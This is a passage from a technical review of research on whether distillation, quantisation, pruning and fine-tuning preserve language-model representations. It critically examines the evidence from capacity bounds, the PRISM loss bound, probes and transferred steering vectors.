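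How the KL term was computed may also matter. To save memory, Tu and colleagues included only the teacher's 8,192 most likely tokens in each context and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, so the student's logits for other tokens had no effect on the loss. The theory above suggests that this constrains the last layer less than ordinary KL training would. Comparing it with a full-vocabulary run would measure the difference.

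It is also unclear how much the CKA term helped. Each model attempted AIME25's 30 problems 16 times, so Nemotron's gain of 0.4 points over KL training alone is about two answers out of 480, well within chance. Its GPQA-D score didn't change. Qwen's gain of 3.8 points on AIME25 is more convincing, especially since its other two scores also rose. But the paper gives no error bars and doesn't compare separate training runs, which could easily differ by a point or two. A useful control would add a different constraint of similar strength, such as a penalty on changing the weights, to test whether preserving geometry matters or any restraint on training would help.

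The method adds little enough overhead to be worth testing further. On Qwen, it increased the time per training step by 0.5% and peak memory by 7%. The student trained with it reached a KL divergence of 0.04 after 4,350 steps, compared with 4,500 without it, so preserving the geometry didn't make the outputs harder to match.

### How many features a narrow student can hold

The students discussed so far had final layers as wide as their teachers', except in the width test on SUB. Many distilled models are narrower, and a narrower layer may be unable to represent everything the teacher does. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) try to calculate how much such a student must lose.

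They start from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. If each feature is inactive for a fraction *α* of the time, they take the number of features that fit in each dimension to be

*g(α)* = 1 / ((1 − *α*) ln(1/(1 − *α*))).

The formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements. The formula gives about 4 features per dimension when each feature is active 10% of the time, and about 27 when each is active 0.76% of the time.

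A student of width *d* then has room for *d·g(α)* features. The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important ones and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The student drops the rest, and its loss can't fall below their combined importance, even with more training or a better objective.

Sarkar and Deka applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024, by training sparse autoencoders on it. At layer 12, they counted 28,665 features, with an average of 218.3 active per token. At that sparsity, the estimated capacity is 26.92 features per dimension. A student of width 128 would therefore have room for 3,446 features and would lose the other 25,219, or 88%. Holding all 28,665 would take a width of 1,065, slightly more than the teacher has.

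These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. Since 1 − *α* is just the share of features active on an average token, the critical width simplifies to

*L* ln(*F*/*L*),

where *F* is the number of features and *L* is the average number active per token. But *L* depends on the sparsity penalty that the researcher chooses. With the same *F* and a stronger penalty that left 100 features active, the critical width would be about 570. The paper also gives two values of *L* for layer 8. Its table has 234.9, while its description of the training has about 7,400, which would put the critical width near 10,600. The formula may be sound, but an autoencoder trained with one setting can't reliably determine where the limit lies.

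Sarkar and Deka then distilled Pythia-410M into five students with the same number of layers. They expected each student's loss to level off, at a higher value for narrower students.

| Student width | Features lost, according to the formula | KL from teacher after training (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
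| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Narrower students did worse, as predicted. But the formula predicts almost no loss at a width of 1,024, where the student still had a divergence of 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this divergence as a fixed "architectural baseline" and add it to the predicted loss at every width. After they also rescaled the predictions, these closely fitted the measured losses of the five students (*R*² = 0.993).

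Too little training is a likely cause of the baseline. The architecture can't be the cause, because the widest student has the teacher's width, depth and vocabulary, so copying the teacher's weights would reduce its divergence to zero. The students trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for Pythia, and the smallest student's loss fell another 2.8% over 10,000 more steps. If training length accounts for the whole loss at width 1,024, it may account for some of the loss at the other widths.

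The close fit is weak support for the theorem because it adjusts two parameters to match only five students. A plain power law in the width, with no reference to features, fits slightly better (*R*² = 0.998), although it has three adjustable parameters. In a toy model where the true features are known, the predicted losses correlated with the measured losses at 0.93, so they ranked the students well, but their absolute values were less accurate. The paper's summary claims a median accuracy above 93%, whereas its results section reports an average *error* of 93.9%.

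### Can broad concepts test a claim about fine features?

If a student of width 128 has lost 88% of its teacher's features, we might expect it to have lost some concepts too. Sarkar and Deka checked six concepts. For each, they collected 2,000 examples and 2,000 non-examples, averaged the layer-12 activations over each text, and fitted a new probe to each model.

| Concept | Width 128 | Width 768 | Width 1,024 | Teacher |
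|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Legal text | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Medical text | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Sports | 94.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Contains code | 86.9% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Question | 75.0% | 75.9% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

All six concepts were still readable at width 128, where accuracy rose or fell by an average of 1.27 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka's explanation is that hundreds of features contribute to a broad concept such as French, and enough of the important ones survive to identify it. In their view, the student loses thousands of fine distinctions that each matter very little.

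This explanation could be right, but the probes can't test it, because they would succeed whether the student had lost 25,000 fine features or none. The 88% figure comes from the formula, not from a measurement of the student.

The probes are weak evidence that the student kept even the broad concepts, because a refitted probe can recognise French or a legal document from a few common words. A student with random weights might therefore pass some of these tests. Fitting the same probes to an untrained student of width 128, or to the input embeddings, would show how much of the accuracy comes from distillation. Each probe was tested on about 800 texts, so the 2.9-point rise for code and the 2.4-point fall for sports could be partly noise, although the paper suggests that they occurred because the student reallocated its capacity.

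For a proper test, a researcher would rank the teacher's fine dictionary features by importance and fit a probe on the student to predict when each one is active. If the theorem is right, the probes should work well down to about rank 3,446 for the student of width 128 and about rank 20,676 for the student of width 768, then become much worse. A gradual decline in accuracy, or a drop at the same rank in both students, would be evidence against the theorem. Sarkar and Deka name this kind of test as an important next step. Because dictionaries differ so much between random seeds, the results would need to be checked with a second dictionary. Rare but important concepts would also need a separate check, because the paper measures a feature's importance by its average squared strength over all text. A feature for dangerous requests could therefore rank near the bottom simply because such requests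 are rare.

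## Predicting worse outputs from changed geometry

A model's loss can't change much if its final-layer activations barely change and its output layer stays the same. In PRISM, Lin and Sun turn this into a formula and use it to predict how much quantisation or fine-tuning will change the loss. The reverse inference is weaker, because similar output probabilities guarantee little about a model's activations.

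### From a moved activation to a changed loss

As before, *g(j)* is the output layer's vector for token *j*, and *x* is the final activation. If the correct next token is *y*, the loss is −log *p(y)*. The gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as *x* moves, is

gradient = Σ *p(j)* (*g(j)* − *g(y)*).

The sum runs over the wrong tokens, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't be longer than *K*, the largest distance between any two token vectors. This holds for every activation, so moving an activation by a distance *s* changes the loss by at most *Ks*. *K* is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.46 for Qwen3-8B-Base. A cruder derivation from the size of the whole output matrix gives 133.8 for Llama.

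The next step is to measure how far the activations moved. Let *ρ* and *ρ′* be the root-mean-square lengths of the original and modified activations. Let *Ω* be the cosine between the two activation matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. Unlike Procrustes similarity, this version of *Ω* allows no rotation, and the means stay in. The mean squared distance between matching activations is then

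*D*² = (*ρ* − *ρ′*)² + 2*ρρ′*(1 − *Ω*).

This is the law of cosines, rearranged. The first term measures the change in scale, and the second measures the change in shape. With scales of 10 and 9 and a similarity of 0.95, the scale term is 1² = 1 and the shape term is 2 × 10 × 9 × 0.05 = 9. The mean squared distance is 10, so *D* is about 3.16. For a model with Llama's *K*, the average loss could change by at most 2.61 × 3.16, or about 8.3.

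Some modifications also change the output layer. To allow for this, Lin and Sun imagine a hybrid that feeds the modified model's activations into the original output layer. The original and the hybrid differ only in their activations, so *KD* bounds the difference in their losses. The hybrid and the modified model differ only in their output layers. If *L* is the root-mean-square distance between the logits that the two output layers give for the same activations, these losses differ by at most √2·*L*. Adding the two parts gives

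change in average loss ≤ *K*√[(*ρ* − *ρ′*)² + 2*ρρ′*(1 − *Ω*)] + √2·*L*.

The last term is zero for the LoRA, GPTQ and BitsAndBytes models in the study because they keep the original output layer. The theorem also holds if the analyst rotates the activations before comparing them, provided the output-layer term includes the same rotation. If QuaRot has rotated a model, using the known rotation removes the false drift from both terms.

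### How well the bound ranks variants

Lin and Sun compared the bound with the measured change in loss for quantised copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. They used 512 examples from each of five benchmarks, which cover multiple-choice questions, short factual answers and mathematics. Each model received the question and the correct answer in one pass, and its loss was the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens.

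The rank correlation between the bound and the change in loss, calculated across the copies for each model and benchmark, averaged 0.875 over the ten combinations, where 1 would mean identical orders. Linear CKA and SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards low-variance directions, both averaged 0.899. The similarity *Ω* alone averaged 0.890. No difference between PRISM's scores and the older ones was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

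An even simpler baseline, ordering the copies by their nominal number of bits, does about as well. On the copies in the published tables, this ordering and the bound each have an average correlation of about 0.85 with the change in loss (the 0.875 comes from a slightly larger set of copies). Most of the ranking task is to establish that 2-bit rounding does more harm than 8-bit rounding, which engineers already know. Choosing among formats with the same number of bits is harder. The tables include four 4-bit copies of Llama, which make six pairs on each of five benchmarks. The bound put 20 of these 30 pairs in the right order, compared with an expected 15 for guessing.

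For LoRA, Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and separately on BBQ, which tests for social bias. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 300 and measured each one's loss on the same five benchmarks. The bound's rank correlation with the change in loss averaged 0.831 over the ten combinations of training set and benchmark. This may also be an easy test, since drift and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so the step number alone might rank the checkpoints well. The correlation was only about 0.30 where the loss soon levelled off, as on SQuAD during BBQ training.

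PRISM's advantage is clearer when very few examples are available. In a separate test on Llama, Lin and Sun computed each score from a small sample and compared its ranking with the loss changes on all 512 examples. The bound in this test uses the best rotation.

| Examples in the sample | Change in loss on the sample | CKA | PRISM bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.795 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| 32 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
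| 128 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| 512 | 1 (the target) | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The loss is the most important comparison, because the same pass through the model produces both the loss and the activations. With eight examples, the activations predicted the full ranking better than the loss did. On Qwen, the bound scored 0.827, CKA 0.819 and the loss 0.755. A plausible reason is that increases and decreases in loss partly cancel in a small sample, whereas distances are never negative and so can't cancel. By the time 32 examples were used, the loss had overtaken the bound, with a score of 0.878. The bound is therefore useful for a quick first screening, but not once a team can run a few dozen more examples.

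Lin and Sun also found that scoring 256 mathematics problems took 8.9 seconds, while generating solutions took 556.7 seconds. Measuring the loss on the same reference answers is just as quick, so this saving doesn't depend on PRISM.

### Which term dominates

The table shows the terms for five comparisons. Scale and shape are parts of *D*², and the next two columns are in the same units as the loss.

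| Modification and benchmark | Scale | Shape | Activation part of bound | Output-layer part | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2-bit GGUF, MMLU | 24 | 9,000 | 248 | 18 | 0.366 |
| Qwen, 6-bit GGUF, SQuAD | 0.2 | 60 | 27 | 77 | 0.021 |
| Qwen, 8-bit BitsAndBytes, SQuAD | 1.3 | 146 | 42 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Llama, LoRA on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA | 35 | 10,000 | 261 | 0 | 2.583 |
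| Qwen, LoRA on BBQ, SQuAD | 122 | 255 | 67 | 0 | 0.135 |

Quantisation mainly changes shape. Across 360 comparisons on seven 8B models, the shape term was typically about 7,700 times the scale term, and it was larger in all but five comparisons. In the most notable case of scale drift, 2-bit rounding increased the length of Qwen's activations on mathematics problems from 273 to 318, but scale still accounted for only about 18% of *D*².

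LoRA also usually changes shape more than scale, but scale can matter. When Qwen was fine-tuned on BBQ, scale contributed about a third of *D*² on SQuAD. The figures for mathematics problems are less reliable. After Llama was fine-tuned on BBQ, the bound for these problems was 0.69, compared with 4.98 for converting the original weights from one 16-bit format to another. Yet fine-tuning changed the loss by 0.061, and the conversion changed it by only 0.0001. Numerical error in *Ω* may have hidden the shape drift, so these figures are weak evidence that scale dominated.

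The output-layer term matters for GGUF copies, whose output layer is also quantised. It exceeds the activation part for Qwen at 4 to 8 bits on SQuAD, but not for Llama at 6 bits or below. The term can be large even when quantising the output layer does little harm. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 6-bit GGUF copy of Qwen had a bound of 115 and a loss change of 0.0045. A 4-bit BitsAndBytes copy had a lower bound, 98, but its loss changed by 0.133, about 30 times as much. This mismatch is much of the reason the bound's rank correlation was only 0.53 in this case. The bound correctly ranked the four copies with an unquantised output layer. Comparisons are safer between copies whose output layers are handled the same way.

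There is no universal cut-off for *Ω* either. On MMLU, the 2-bit copy of Llama had a similarity of 0.775 and the 2-bit copy of Qwen 0.982, yet Qwen's loss changed more. If all of a model's activations share a large constant component, *Ω* can stay high while the differences between inputs change considerably.

### Why the bound is so loose

For 2-bit Llama on MMLU, the full bound is 266 and the measured change is 0.366, about 700 times smaller. The bound is useless as an absolute limit, because a model that gave each of Llama's 128,256 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 11.8.

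The bound is loose because it combines several worst cases. The gradient reaches its limit *K* only if the model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong token whose vector is as far as possible from the correct one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the wrong tokens share only 0.1, and the gradient is at most a tenth of *K*. The bound also assumes that the activation moves exactly along the gradient, but a random movement in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction. Together, these two effects would make the bound about 640 times too large. The gap grows further because the loss rises on some tokens and falls on others, so the changes partly cancel.

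A loose bound can still rank copies usefully. *K* is the same for every copy of a model, so multiplying by it doesn't change the ranking of their activation terms. The remaining looseness varies from a factor of about 700 for 2-bit Llama to over 100,000 for an 8-bit copy on the same benchmark. The ranking is still useful because heavier rounding generally increases both drift and the change in loss. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the order, and a copy with a lower bound can have a larger change in loss, as happened with the two Qwen copies on ARC.

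### Using the shape term to reduce forgetting

If drift causes forgetting, penalising drift during fine-tuning should reduce forgetting. Lin and Sun added 1 − *Ω* to the training loss. They measured it on 32 reference sequences that weren't in the fine-tuning data, with the original model's activations as the fixed target. They compared this penalty with continued training on the reference sequences (replay), two penalties on changing the weights (L2-SP and EWC), and LoRA limited to the top 16 layers. The table gives averages over three runs of fine-tuning Llama on TruthfulQA.

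| Method | Change in loss on the five other benchmarks | Loss on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Shape penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| LoRA on the top 16 layers only | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The shape penalty reduced forgetting by 17% and gave the lowest loss on the new task. The top-layer method halved forgetting compared with ordinary LoRA. Lin and Sun attribute this to its learning the new task less well, but its task loss, though higher than with the shape penalty, was lower than with ordinary LoRA. A developer who cares mainly about forgetting might reasonably choose the top-layer method.

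The results on BBQ are a reason not to treat *Ω* as a measure of retained ability. The penalty raised Llama's average similarity from 0.93 to 0.98, but the average change in loss also rose, from 0.179 to 0.195. On ARC, similarity rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while the change in loss nearly doubled, from 0.078 to 0.154. On Qwen, the penalty made no clear difference after either task, which Lin and Sun attribute to how little that model's shape had drifted.

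"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word for some of these changes. The bound and the tables use the absolute change in loss, so an improvement counts as much as a deterioration. BBQ is a multiple-choice test, and training on it could plausibly have made Llama better at the multiple-choice format that ARC and MMLU also use. Reporting whether each loss rose or fell would show which changes were improvements.

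### REPS and a correlation of 0.988

*Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?* (Shinde and Sharma, 2026) proposes a score called REPS, which combines effective rank, the share of neurons that remain active, the separation between classes, and the similarity between the variance spectra of the original and compressed models. The paper tests REPS on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. REPS had a correlation of 0.988 with the loss of accuracy after compression, compared with 0.141 for the similarity of the weights.

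Results from one small network on ten classes support only a narrow claim. Class separation is closely related to accuracy because the final layer has to separate the same classes, so a score that includes it should track accuracy on them. This doesn't show that the score tracks concepts outside the training labels, and a language model has thousands of those. The score's other components have the same limitations as the spectra and neuron counts described earlier.

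The correlation may depend on a few badly damaged models. Suppose nine compressed models have small, unrelated changes in score and accuracy, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a tenth falls by 30 points on both. The correlation over all ten is then about 0.99, although the score can't rank the other nine by their change in accuracy. A rank correlation among mildly compressed models would be a better test, and it would need repeating on other architectures and on language models.

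### What a small change in loss leaves open

PRISM guarantees that small drift, with little change to the output layer, limits the change in average loss. However, a small change in loss doesn't show that drift was small. Lin and Sun tested a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on SQuAD and found that its 2-bit GGUF copy had a similarity of 0.81 and a loss change of 0.014. The 4-bit copy had drifted much less, with a similarity of 0.97, but its loss changed by 0.132. Drift may have little effect on average loss because it lies in directions that hardly affect the correct answer's probability, or because increases and decreases in loss cancel out.

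The guarantee also concerns an average over the reference data. Suppose every activation has length 10, one input in 1,000 contains a particular concept, and the modified model rotates only those inputs' activations, by 90 degrees. The squared distance is 200 on the affected inputs but only 0.2 on average, so *Ω* is 0.999. If the loss on the affected inputs rises by 5, the average loss rises by 0.005, about as much as 6-bit rounding changed Llama's loss on MMLU. Even if eight inputs were enough to rank the copies by average loss, a random sample of that size would have a 99% chance of containing no input with the concept.

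Compression can concentrate its damage in this way. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* reports that image classifiers with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a small subset of images, which pruning systematically affected more than the rest. In the example above, measuring *Ω* separately on inputs that contain the concept would give 0 and reveal the drift.

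Even without rare inputs, a small overall drift may be large enough to disrupt a weak concept. If a frozen probe's weight vector *w* has length 1, the root-mean-square change in its scores on the final layer is at most *D*. Converting Llama to another 16-bit format gave a *D* of about 2.5 on MMLU. If the examples with and without a concept are only 2 apart along *w*, the conversion could have mixed them up without exceeding this limit, although it probably didn't. The limit also doesn't apply to a probe at layer 12, because PRISM compares only the activations that enter the output layer.

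## Interventions that test whether a concept is still used

A probe can detect a concept that later layers don't use. Those layers respond only to certain directions in the activations, and the concept may lie along a different one. An earlier layer may also have already used the concept. For example, an early layer might detect that a text is French and a middle layer might use this to choose French words, while the information stays in the activations for many more layers.

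In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted probes to tell true answers from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also added the direction for truth to the activations and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. The increase was 0.455 at layer 10 of 32 but only 0.011 at layer 28, where the best probe still had an AUC of 0.937. Someone who probed only layer 28 of a modified model could therefore find the concept intact without learning whether the model still used it.

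### Steering and removal, step by step

As in the cosine test, *v* and *v′* are the original and modified models' directions for a concept. A steering test has three steps:

1. Add *v* to the original model's activations at one layer and measure the change in its output, *S*(*v*). For sentiment, this could be the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones.
2. Add *v* to the modified model's activations at the same layer and measure the change, *S′*(*v*).
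3. Add the modified model's own direction, *v′*, and measure *S′*(*v′*).

The normalised gain compares the last two results:

gain = *S′*(*v*) / *S′*(*v′*).

If the output measure is a test score, each *S′* is the score with the vector minus the score without it. For example, if the modified model scores 40 without steering, 55 with the original model's direction and 60 with its own, the gain is 15/20, or 0.75. The original's direction corresponds to a frozen probe, and the modified model's own direction to a refitted probe.

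The gain can be 1 even if the modified model uses the concept less than the original did. For example, if *v* shifted the original's output by 2, and both *v* and *v′* shift the modified model's output by 1, the gain is 1 although the response has halved. The first step is meant to detect this drop.

Steering strength also matters, because a strong enough push in any direction changes the output. Sadeghi and Becker replace each activation *x* with *x + a*‖*x*‖*w*, where *w* is a unit-length direction and *a* sets the strength. They measure the side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and steered predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compare directions at strengths that give the same side effect, so that a direction doesn't score better just because it disturbs the model more.

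Steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test reliance, the researcher removes the concept and checks whether the output changes. Removing a unit direction *w* means replacing the activation *x* with *x* − (*x·w*)*w*. Removing a dictionary feature means subtracting its decoder vector times the feature's strength. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

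### Why a good probe can steer badly

Suppose a concept adds 2 to an activation's first coordinate and 1 to its second, and only the first affects the output. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The best linear probe divides each shift by the coordinate's variance, which gives weights of 0.125 and 4, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. If each class is normally distributed, this probe's AUC is 0.93, compared with 0.67 for a probe along the difference between the class averages. But moving the activation a distance of 1 along the best probe's weights raises the first coordinate by only 0.03, while moving it the same distance along the difference raises it by 0.89.

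Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*.

Here Δ*μ* is the difference between the class averages, and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small *λ* fully accounts for the spread within classes, as a good probe does, and a very large *λ* gives Δ*μ*. The value of *λ* is given in units of *τ*, the average variance per coordinate.

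The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Probing worked best near *λ* = *τ*, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at Δ*μ*. Steering worked best with *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*, where the direction is much closer to Δ*μ*. In a wider check of ten layers per model, the best steering direction was closer to Δ*μ* than the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

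How much of the steering effect was lost by using a probe's weights depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at *τ* had 21 to 64% of the effect of Δ*μ*. For sentiment it had 76 to 100%, but the probe's input was up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the probe's input was the steering prompts instead, the figure for sentiment fell to between 22 and 54%.

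Gemma's Δ*μ* barely worked as a probe (AUC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), but it still steered the model. So neither probing nor steering can replace the other as a test. A researcher who has only a probe's weights should also compute Δ*μ* before concluding that a modified model no longer responds to the concept.

### Carrying a direction into another model

A quantised copy normally shares the original's coordinates, so *v* can be used unchanged. If a student has a different width, *v* must be converted, and the correct conversion depends on whether *v* is used to read the concept from activations or to steer the model.

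Suppose model B's activations are model A's with the second coordinate multiplied by 10. A concept that adds (1, 1) to A's activations adds (1, 10) to B's, so (1, 10) is the steering vector for B. A probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (1, 0.1) in B to give the same scores. The steering vector and the probe weights are therefore identical in A but about 79 degrees apart in B.

Let *M* be the matrix that predicts B's activations from A's, and *N* the matrix that predicts A's from B's. A steering direction *v* is a change in A's activations, so it becomes *Mv* in B. A probe with weights *w* gives A's activation *x* the score *w·x*. Replacing *x* with *Ny*, its prediction from B's activation *y*, gives *w·Ny*, or (*Nᵀw*)·*y*, so the probe's weights become *Nᵀw*. Constant offsets shift the scores but don't affect either vector. If the map is a rotation, *N* is the transpose of *M*, so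 both vectors are multiplied by *M*.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted both matrices for every pair of their three models on 12,800 neutral texts. They calculated the share of the target probe's AUC above 0.5 that each carried probe kept, and the normalised gain for each carried Δ*μ*. They also swapped the two conversions as controls. A third concept, "unknown", marked trivia questions that the model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Steering towards this concept made the model output "I don't know" more often.

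| Share of the target's own result | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, correct conversion | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Probing, swapped conversion | 0.10 to 0.87 | −0.10 to 0.86 | not reported |
| Steering, correct conversion | 0.44 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.93 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| Steering, swapped conversion | −0.13 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.85 | not reported |

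The swapped conversion gave worse steering results in all twelve pairs for both truthfulness and sentiment. It also ruined probing in every pair that led into Gemma. A team that used one conversion for both purposes could therefore attribute its own error to the model. A purely orthogonal map, tested only for probing, did about as well as the correct conversion in ten of the twelve pairs.

Probes seem to transfer better than steering directions, but part of the gap comes from measuring probes by AUC. When its AUC is near 1, a probe can lose a third of the separation between classes and still keep about 85% of its AUC above chance. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of their separation. By that measure they beat steering in nine of the twelve pairs, compared with eleven by AUC. The pairs also come from only three models, and nine of the twelve were inconclusive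 by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

The matrices may also account for some of the steering loss. They explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. These models come from separate families, so the results don't measure how well distillation preserves a concept's use, and a distilled student might do better.

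Steering with a random direction is another useful control. On questions where the models gave wrong and inconsistent answers, steering with each model's own "unknown" direction raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. A gain of 0.3 in Qwen would therefore be no better than that of a random direction (9/30).

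### Directions that work while pointing the wrong way

The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δ*μ*, but steered 72% and 70% as strongly. The "unknown" direction carried from Qwen had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's, but raised the rate of "I don't know" by 7 points, 40% of the effect of Gemma's own.

This can happen when most of a direction's length has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose only the first coordinate affects the output, the target's own direction is (1, 3) and the carried one is (1, −1). Their cosine is −0.45, yet both raise the first coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker offer a similar explanation for Gemma, whose Δ*μ* for sentiment separates the classes so poorly that most of it probably lies along irrelevant directions. The carried and original sentiment directions did have positive cosines in the part of the range where probes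 work well. Sadeghi and Becker didn't try reversing the sign of the carried "unknown" vector, which would be a good further check because a real effect should also reverse.

A low or negative cosine between the original's direction and the modified model's is therefore poor evidence that the old direction has stopped working.

### Reasoning vectors in fine-tuned models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved steering vectors between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same models. They froze each model's weights, added one vector at every layer, and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems instead of computing them from labelled examples. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such vectors raised the average score on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% when all the weights were trained.

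For a test of preservation, the relevant cases are those in which the base model's vectors go into a later version.

| Base model | Version steered | Score without vectors | With the base model's vectors | With its own vectors | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| | Mathematics | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.55 |
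| | Mathematics | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematical performance. That is plausible for the instruction-tuned models but seems too strong for the mathematics models, where the old vectors gave only about a third of the available improvement. Even the gain of 0.94 needs careful interpretation, because the vectors added 22.2 points to the base model they came from but only 9.8 to its instruction-tuned version, which started from a higher score.

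The gain also depends on which model the vectors come from. It was 0.74 when they moved from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B to the base model, and 0.32 the other way. The angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so the gain can't be a simple measure of how well they align.

Some of the ratios are unstable. The mathematics version's vectors had a gain of −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this represents a loss of only about one point, because that model's own vectors added just 3.1 points. The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.0, with a reported uncertainty of 5.9 points. Its gain from the instruction-tuned version's vectors was 0.36, but it would be 0.16 if the baseline were 5.9 points higher and 0.48 if it were 5.9 points lower.

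The prompt format made an even larger difference. Both versions used the same template for the Llama result of 0.74. When the instruction-tuned model used a different template, the base model's vectors barely changed its score, from 11.8 to 11.7, while the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised it to 26.1. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so a failed transfer may come from the prompt alone.

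It is also unclear how much these vectors have to do with reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Without the vector, adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement, and always choosing the most probable next token raised the model's score from 14.3% to 24.8%. The transferred vectors cover every layer and may do much more, but part of their gain could come from a shared way of opening an answer or from less random token choice. Comparing them with these two changes in each recipient model would show how much of the gain needs another explanation.

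### When the original vector was poor

A low gain may also mean that the vector never worked well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants and found that steering effects varied between prompts and were unreliable for many of the behaviours.

Two properties of the activations predicted how reliably steering worked. The first was how closely the differences between activations with and without the behaviour agreed in direction across training examples. If these differences scatter widely, their average may describe none of them well. The second was how clearly activations with the behaviour separated from those without it along the steering direction. Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

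Suppose a vector shifts the original model's output by 0.2 on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so a second sample of 100 prompts could easily give an average of 0.05 on the same model. If the second sample were run on a quantised copy instead, a researcher might wrongly conclude that quantisation had removed three quarters of the concept's influence.

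The split-half check used for cosines also applies to steering. The researcher computes a vector from each half of the examples and steers the original model with each one. If the two effects differ by a factor of two, a gain of 0.5 in the modified model is within the noise floor. The researcher should also drop any concept whose vector has little effect on the original model.

Both models also need the same prompts. In Sadeghi and Becker's matched-text test, removing an instruction from the prompt and changing a separator cut the effect of Gemma's truthfulness direction from 0.56 to 0.19. Braun found that vectors computed from differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, which is another reason not to judge a transfer by cosine similarity.

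### Removing features from pruned models

Borobia and colleagues removed features to test whether those that survive pruning affect the output most. They ranked features by how closely their decoder vectors matched between the original model's dictionary and the pruned model's, and took the 100 best and 100 worst matches. For each feature, they encoded the activations, set the feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model. They then measured the KL divergence from the normal prediction at the last token of 64 prompts.

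| Model | Version | KL, 100 best-preserved features | KL, 100 worst-preserved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Original | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| | 30% pruned (Wanda) | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| | 30% pruned (Wanda) | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| | 30% pruned (Wanda) | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The two groups differ by at most 1.2%, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance. However, the test probably couldn't have detected a difference.

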